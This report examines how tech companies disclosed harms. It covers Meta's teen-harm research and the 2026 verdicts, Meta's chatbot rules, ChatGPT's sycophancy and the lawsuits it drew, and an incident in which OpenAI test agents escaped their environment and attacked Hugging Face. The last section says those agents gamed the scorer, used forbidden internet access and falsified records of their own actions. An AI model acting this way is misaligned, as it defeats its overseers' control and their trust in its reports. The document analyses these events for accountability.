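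The average effect was tiny, as Ferguson says, but an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If 5% of users improved by 0.76 standard deviations and the rest did not change, the average would also be 0.038. Participants spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with other things people do on their phones. Northeastern Global News quoted David Lazer, one of the academics, who found it remarkable that participants still felt better. They also knew what they had given up.

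The publication of this experiment makes it hard to argue that Meta suppressed all research of this kind, but it doesn't rebut the narrower charge about Project Mercury. The school districts' lawyers also alleged that Meta had told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer could have been literally true, because the quoted result concerns "people" in general, but members of Congress would probably still have wanted to know about the result.

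### Charges without the documents

The public could read the lawyers' quotations from the Project Mercury documents but not the documents themselves. Meta asked the court to strike the documents from the filing. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Stone said Meta objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, not to all unsealing.

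The Reuters story about the court filings also changed between versions. KSL's early version, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, described a study of both Facebook and Instagram and said staff had assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, that the study's conclusions were valid. The later version in Insurance Journal mentions only Facebook and an unnamed employee, and leaves out Clegg. Without the documents, readers could not tell what had been wrong with the first version.

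In the early version, the lawyers also alleged that Meta had required 17 violations for attempted sex trafficking before it removed an account, and that it knew getting more engagement from teenagers meant showing them more harmful content. Stone answered the first allegation by saying that Meta's current policy is to remove such accounts as soon as someone flags them, which does not address the earlier threshold. He also accused the lawyers of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

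The allegations against the other companies were generally less detailed. One concerned TikTok's sponsorship of the National PTA, an American parent-teacher association. According to the filing, TikTok officials boasted that the PTA would "do whatever we want". TikTok did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Meta may simply have behaved worse than its rivals. But it had also done a lot of research, which had already made it look worse than them in 2021. Lawyers had learned from that year's leak what to ask for, and the states began their investigation the same year.

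### Zuckerberg's email about research

An email from Mark Zuckerberg is also relevant to whether a company gains by not looking for harm. He sent it to senior executives on 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram and teenage girls. According to The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, he wondered whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues".

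The email became public in February 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Punto Informatico's *Zuckerberg invidia Apple* reported that the email's subject line described it as privileged and confidential. That label alone does not make a message privileged.

Zuckerberg compared Meta with Apple, which as far as he knew employed nobody to review content and gave users no way to report messages in iMessage. Apple treated users as responsible for what they did, he wrote, and had not built up staff or studies on the drawbacks of that approach. He thought this had worked surprisingly well. He also complained that Meta's many reports of child sexual abuse material made it "seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms", according to a passage from The Verge quoted by 9to5Mac.

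The economists' models describe this same incentive to avoid looking for problems. The email shows that the head of the largest social media company had noticed the incentive, but not that he acted on it. He also wrote that Meta deserved praise for its research. Some coverage went further than the quoted passages. For example, Exame's *Inspirada pela Apple, Meta avaliou ocultar pesquisas sobre segurança infantil, indicam e-mails* (2026) reported that he had suggested hiding results.

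His executives defended the research. David Ginsberg, a vice president, argued that Meta needed it to build good products, regardless of its effect on the company's image. Javier Olivan, another vice president, agreed that it was useful but wanted to stop the leaks. Guy Rosen, who led the work on harmful content, suggested centralizing the teams that handled sensitive subjects. Spider's Web's *Wychodzą kolejne brudy z wnętrza Facebooka. Bagno, to jak nic nie powiedzieć* (2026) adds that managers also discussed closing some teams and paying outsiders to do the studies.

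Meta kept its research on social harms but controlled it more closely, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg (Meta) sopesó dejar de investigar daños sociales en sus plataformas* (2026). A letter about the 2025 whistleblowers' claims, published by Senator Blackburn's office, describes documents about a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review before staff could study subjects such as human trafficking. Meta told The Verge that it remains committed to transparent research.

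The email makes the worry that leaks discourage research more credible than it was when the evidence came mainly from former employees. The replies are just as important. A lawyer trying to embarrass Meta would have had little reason to quote them, but they became public because reporters could see the exchange and not only its most damaging sentence.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The jurors found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Because the jury found concealment as well as harm, the verdict establishes more than an embarrassing memo can.

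The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages to a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram well before its minimum age of 13. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube's owner, Google, owed $1.8 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

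Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes internal Meta documents about attracting children that Kaley's lawyers showed the jury. In one, an employee wrote, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to a memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew children under 13 used Instagram and valued them as future users, but they cannot show whether Instagram made Kaley ill.

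Zuckerberg acknowledged in testimony that Meta had known about users under 13. He said he wished the company had found them faster but that it had eventually reached the right place, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*. Instagram head Adam Mosseri called extreme use "problematic" but not an addiction. Zuckerberg also asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. That was a weak answer to a claim of addiction, since addicted people often keep using something that makes them miserable.

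Both companies disputed the cause of Kaley's troubles. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos.

According to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had been a "substantial factor" in causing her illness. It did not have to find that social media was the only cause. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The majority found that the companies knew, or should have expected, that their design was dangerous to minors, and that they had failed to warn users adequately.

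The judge had told jurors to disregard the posts and videos Kaley saw. Section 230 of a 1996 American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The verdict therefore reveals much about how the apps held her attention but little about which posts the ranking chose for her.

### Appeals and further rulings

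Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or a judgment overturning the Los Angeles verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a second phase of the trial without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers public health or safety. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and to introduce safety measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) quotes his finding that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers.

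Facebook's data scientists had written something similar about its feed in 2018, but this time a judge had heard three weeks of testimony, including Meta's side. Biedscheid did not order changes to the recommendation software or restrict endless scrolling and autoplay. He cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

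A separate New Mexico case dealt with what Meta had told users about privacy and hate speech. A Meta vice president testified that criticisms by Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, and by a law firm it had worked with came from a lack of understanding, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*. That is harder to believe of the company's second most senior manager than of a junior analyst, although an executive may misjudge a technical system. The jury found against Meta, and in October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty, which Meta said it would appeal.

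| Case | Result | Who decided | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, consumer protection | $375 million | Jury, March | Meta was challenging it |
| Los Angeles, KGM | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Jury, March | Trial judge upheld it; Meta had appealed |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | $567 million and safety measures | Judge, August | Meta planned to appeal |
| States' case in Oakland | Up to about $18 billion from Meta, and design changes | Settlement, August | No finding of wrongdoing |
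| New Mexico, privacy and hate speech | $25 billion | Jury on liability, judge on the penalty, October | Meta planned to appeal |
| Los Angeles, SJ and KDB | Settled by all four companies | Settlements, the last in November | No verdict |

### Trials that stopped early

The states' case reached trial in a federal court in Oakland in August 2026. Meta settled the day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg could take the stand. Early reports put the settlement at about $17 billion. Later reports put it at up to $18 billion, with $5 billion depending on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

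The settlement covers parts of the feed that Biedscheid had said he could not change. Teenagers in the participating states would get a default limit of two hours a day and the option of a feed without personalised ranking. The deal needed a judge's approval and set no legal precedent, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026).

The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, so no jury in its case decided whether Meta had buried Project Mercury. In the Los Angeles court, another young plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped the claims against Meta. The second trial there ended before opening statements when Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November.

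Companies settle to save legal fees and limit their losses, but The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling also spares executives from testifying and means fewer internal documents become public. Some of the most damaging documents may therefore be in cases that never reached a jury. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is so, or whether the files were unremarkable and the companies just wanted to avoid the risk of another verdict.

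Even so, documents have continued to come out. In October 2026, newly unredacted court papers described an internal goal at Meta to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta had also rebuffed employees who wanted to study how its products affected teenagers' health. The written goal doesn't prove that anyone carried it out, and a witness who could have explained it will now be much harder to question in public.

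## Chatbot harms revealed by the press and lawsuits

Reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers have also exposed chatbot failures that the developers had not explained. Reuters obtained Meta's rules for how its chatbots could talk to children, and the New York Times found out what OpenAI's staff had said before the release about ChatGPT's flattery. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. These failures could seriously hurt people, while the goblins and Claude's stray Thai greetings were unlikely to.

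### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which answers staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One acceptable answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could claim that a living British royal had a disease, as long as it added that the story was false.

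Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version.

Calling the examples "erroneous" is a weak explanation, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. In a post-mortem, Meta would have had to explain how they all came to approve a document with examples that broke company policy.

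Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and was temporarily limiting which characters teenagers could use (Reuters, 2025). A spokeswoman conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes" (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley had already demanded that Meta preserve its records and give them to Congress.

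In January 2026, the public learned more about the decisions behind the chatbots from employees' emails and messages, which New Mexico had obtained through discovery. The state's lawsuit later produced a $375 million verdict. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents show that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee said colleagues had "pushed hard" for those controls.

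Stone said the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selected information. The state did choose the messages, but they include Zuckerberg's objection to explicit conversations, which helps Meta.

Meta's chatbot rules fit poorly with the idea that companies explain any fault they can trace and reverse. The fault came from a few passages in a document, and Meta deleted those passages soon after a reporter asked about them. But outsiders could not see the rules. Journalists had already found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, and without the document, readers could easily have assumed that Meta did not intend this behavior.

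### A second account of ChatGPT's flattery

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published its post-mortem on the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Nearly seven months later, the New York Times published a much longer reconstruction, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

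| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Staff had discussed sycophancy "for a while" | In March, users sent OpenAI's leaders puzzling emails about their conversations |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Users were also more likely to come back daily |
| Testers | Some thought it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | They found it too eager to validate users, and staff set up a channel to discuss sycophancy |
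| Cause | Several changes, including a reward based on users' ratings | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| Decision to launch | Good metrics outweighed the testers' unease | The same |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | One that Sam Altman, the chief executive, also considered too flattering |
| People harmed | Risks in general terms | Nearly 50 mental health crises, including three deaths |

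The reporters' sources confirmed OpenAI's main explanation. This is to the company's credit, since a false explanation would have been hard to maintain with so many employees talking to reporters.

The two accounts conflict most over whether the testers had flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the problem. A member of that team said the update, known inside the company as HH, had felt off. OpenAI's denial could be literally true if nobody used the word "sycophancy" when reporting on the tests. But the post still gives the impression that the testers had only a vague feeling about style, when some had apparently identified the fault.

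OpenAI's description of the rollback was also incomplete. The company restored a version from late March, known as GG, which had improved the model's maths, science and coding. After the episode, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. The rollback therefore returned users to a milder form of the same fault, which is consistent with GPT-4o's comparatively poor sycophancy score that August.

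The reporters also explained that the A/B test was so persuasive because, by April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to be careful with this measure. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and on average the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study shows that frequent use can be a poor sign of how well a product serves someone, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or unwell people may use chatbots more.

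In the March emails, users wrote that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this had put the behaviour "on our radar". Counted from these emails, the post-mortem took between one and two months to appear, rather than just over eight days. But the emails were about earlier versions of the model, so the longer figure applies to ChatGPT's general tendency to flatter and the shorter one to the April update.

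Some employees had worried about such harm much earlier. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The early worry makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected trouble, although it concerned another company's app and did not point to the particular fault of 2025.

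Readers of the Times cannot see the emails or Slack messages, and people who left OpenAI unhappy may remember the warnings more clearly than the replies. The nearly 50 crises are the ones reporters found, so they cannot show how common such crises are.

### How many users were in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these harms are. Its figures are the main voluntary disclosure of a chatbot harm that no single user could have detected. The last column is based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

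| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI published only percentages, and journalists worked out the numbers of people. Facebook's reports of hate speech as a share of all views were reassuring in the same way, but OpenAI at least also gave the share of users. Wired added the last two rows to get 2.4 million people, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. OpenAI warned that the groups overlap, so the total could be between 1.2 million and 2.4 million.

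To get these figures, OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to classify real conversations. Such rare signs are difficult to measure. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis. A system that detects 80% of them, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, will flag 560 people correctly and about 999 wrongly. Counting every flag would more than double the true rate. A stricter system that missed most cases would give a rate that was too low. OpenAI explained this problem but did not say how often its system made either mistake.

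The estimates also do not cover the worst period. OpenAI's safety team analysed the conversations after August 2025, when GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and most of the crises in the Times report happened before that. OpenAI did not say whether the rates were higher in the spring, or whether they differed from the rates among people who do not use ChatGPT. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of this distress the chatbot caused and how much users already had.

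Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This is a fair warning about how many people could be vulnerable, and it is consistent with the 0.07% figure, which includes only people who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

In the same post, OpenAI reported large improvements in how the model answers people in distress. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found that an October update followed the company's guides 92% of the time, up from 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found 39% fewer bad answers, a much smaller gain. The two results are not strictly comparable, because they came from different conversations and compared the update with different older models.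 But OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to grade it, which raises the same doubt as its sycophancy scores for GPT-5. The clinicians' verdict is uncertain too, because they agreed with each other on only 71–77% of answers.

OpenAI published the post on 27 October 2025, seven to eight months after the March emails. This was fairly quick compared with Facebook, which took several years to acknowledge its ranking problem. The post came two months after the first of the lawsuits described below and shortly before seven more. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that same month that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, neither of which the post mentioned.

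### The Raine case and those that followed

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Adam died in April 2025. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before the update that OpenAI's post-mortem examined, so that update alone could not explain his case.

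After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The company had said in its May post that it tested answers to questions about suicide, but it did not mention this weakness there.

In its November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The referrals are compatible with the parents' main charge, since a chatbot that recommends a helpline can still discourage a boy from confiding in his family at other times.

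Each side tried to correct the other's selection of quotations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint used parts of Adam's chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

A family can often read everything ChatGPT wrote in these transcripts, whereas hardly anyone has a complete record of what Instagram showed a teenager, which is the subject of the lawsuits over feeds. Lawyers in the chatbot cases can therefore establish what the product did without a leak or the company's help, but they still need the company's files to find out what its managers knew.

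Later complaints focus on how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), lawsuits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google presented its own. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida's June 2026 lawsuit alleges Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

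If these claims are true, they are strong evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but they explain less about the model's flattery, because OpenAI changed the model's behaviour repeatedly over the following year. Longer testing in 2024 might also have missed the flattery, since OpenAI admitted a year later that its release process still had no test for sycophancy.

A California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the claims in the first eight cases. Five of those cases concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By October OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, and eight more states had sued it over harm to children and other vulnerable users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that no system is perfect and that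 the company would keep improving its protections.

One of the newest suits, over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, may be harder for OpenAI to answer than the Raines'. According to the complaint, Habib had no history of mental illness. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the plaintiffs' lawyers can prove this, OpenAI could not point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did with Adam Raine. They would still have to show that the conversations caused Habib's death.

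As of late October 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was to blame in any of these cases. In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself, continue its lawsuit alongside one brought for his mother's estate. The judge ruled only on whether both suits could run at the same time. On 21 October OpenAI asked another court to dismiss three cases over a shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026).

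Discovery in the injury suits does not seem to have made any of OpenAI's internal documents public either. Florida's complaint quotes an email in which Jan Leike, who led a team on controlling future AI, told the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first and safety third. But that complaint opened the case, so the state must have got the email some way other than discovery. The email is strong evidence of one senior researcher's opinion in 2024, but it is not about distressed ChatGPT users.

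The lack of documents is weak evidence about what OpenAI's files contain, because the oldest of these cases was only 14 months old that October and the messages about Meta's feeds took much longer to emerge.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that product liability law covers only products, so a court that agreed with OpenAI could reject many of the claims. It could do so before the plaintiffs' lawyers had seen much of the company's correspondence.

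### Character.AI and Grok's images

An earlier case involved Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead on claims of defective design and failure to warn. The National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for these claims, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question remained open. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

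In January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok filled X with nude images of people who had not consented, some of them reportedly minors. The European Union and California's attorney general opened investigations, and some governments banned the chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026). As with Grok's antisemitic posts, anyone on X could see the failure. But it is unclear whether xAI published an account of the cause, as it did in its July 2025 apology, so the episode is poor evidence of whether the company had stayed open or become more secretive.

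xAI blamed the earlier posts on old instructions that a code update had revived. The images would have been harder to explain, because xAI would have had to say which requests it had decided to allow and how it had tested the restrictions, and regulators and victims could have used the answers against it.

About a month later, the transcript of Elon Musk's September 2025 deposition became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI. In it he said, "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT." A developer that admits harm to its users can evidently expect competitors as well as lawyers to quote the admission.

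### Candour after the lawsuits

OpenAI became more guarded about individual cases after families sued. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company told readers that court processes can be "opaque" and asked them to "reserve judgment" until the facts emerged. This is ordinary legal caution, and OpenAI also has users' privacy to consider. As a result, it no longer offers the kind of detail it gave about the April update.

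Companies that publish their chatbots' rules risk having them used in court. In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that she died after GPT-4o planned how she could stop taking her medication. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's public Model Spec, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less force. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they argue in the complaint, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If OpenAI had kept its rules private, as Meta did, the lawyers would have needed a leak or discovery to make this argument.

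Yet the risk of liability did not stop OpenAI from publishing. About a week after the Raines sued, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a more careful model. Two months after the suit, with the case still pending, it released estimates of distress among its users, even though plaintiffs could quote them. In February 2026 it described tests that simulate long conversations, a setting where it had admitted its safeguards were weak, and in May it reported on its work to detect risks that become clear only over time.

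OpenAI was not fully open before the lawsuits either. Its May 2025 post left out the Slack channel, the rise in daily use and the faults of the version it restored. The company's lawyers may have foreseen lawsuits, so concern about liability may still have influenced what it left out. But the omissions suggest that OpenAI was already more willing to explain the technical causes of a failure than to describe what its managers had known.

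The later posts mostly describe current safeguards and include very little about past decisions. This may be partly because the causes are hard to isolate. Engineers could identify the April update as the cause by comparing it with the previous version, but nobody can test how Adam Raine's last months would have gone with a different chatbot. He had talked to ChatGPT for weeks and, according to OpenAI, had been suicidal for years.

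OpenAI has not said who decided to restore GG, what its sycophancy scores were at the time, or what happened to the March emails after Altman forwarded them. It could disclose all of this without taking a position on what caused a particular death. Lawyers for the families have good reason to ask for records that would answer these questions.

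## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026, and who reported it

In summer 2026, AI developers began reporting failures in which their models had got into other organisations' computers. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by writing and running code with little supervision. The affected organisations also had evidence of what happened, whereas OpenAI had held nearly all the evidence about why ChatGPT flattered its users.

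In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The victim spoke first

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not say whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff linked the company's agents to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

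OpenAI disclosed the hack one day after learning of it, faster than in any of its chatbot post-mortems. The essay *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* gives the company some credit for speed, but points out that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities and that OpenAI could hardly have hoped to keep it quiet.

The lag is much longer if counted from the first sign of trouble inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages during training on 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet use. On 5 July staff opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the people in charge did not know how significant the messages were. They fixed what they had found and restarted the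 tests. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the late May sighting to say anything about the Hugging Face attack, and three months to publish its full report, on 26 August.

Most of that delay seems to have come from poor monitoring and poor communication between teams. OpenAI could not disclose an attack it did not know about, and its question to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests that it did not yet suspect itself. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI conceded that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

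Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a talk OpenAI's staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. In that version, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Both accounts could be accurate, since an internal alert could have started the investigation and Hugging Face's answer could have completed it. The first post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems, but did not mention the exchange about credentials.

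OpenAI corrected other parts of its first post in dated updates. It had originally described the main model as "pre-release", which suggested that it planned to release it. A week later, it said the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release.

### What the outside investigators could see

Three outside researchers published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's full report. Two work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of computing they used.

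OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore could not assess the warnings from May or the week in July before OpenAI realised what had happened, which matter most for judging its candour.

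OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had thought and done. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts.

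To find out what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Even if they had traced all 100, as many as 3% of the messages on the board could plausibly have come from agents they had never seen. But the test did not depend on OpenAI's choice of transcripts, so it is much better evidence than an assurance from the company.

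The records were less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they had most of it analysed by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered agents in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and warned that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

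### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the investigators disagreed at first about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

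OpenAI's account of 26 August falls between the two. The company still called looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but it also said that most agents continued after finding the right answer because of concerns about the scorer. (The scorer did not check for the things that concerned them, so the attack could not have improved their results.) OpenAI's own evidence therefore supports the investigators. The difference matters because an agent that tries to mislead its examiner also makes other test results and the developer's logs harder to trust.

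The two accounts also differ on how hard the test was. OpenAI said that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break in the intended way. Both figures may be right, since a model can sometimes reach a correct answer in an unintended way.

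Forlini noticed that Hugging Face's post-mortem contained code and other technical evidence that OpenAI's report lacked, and that OpenAI had not included the instructions it gave the agents. The investigators reported some of these instructions, in which OpenAI told agents to use one specified flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used another method.

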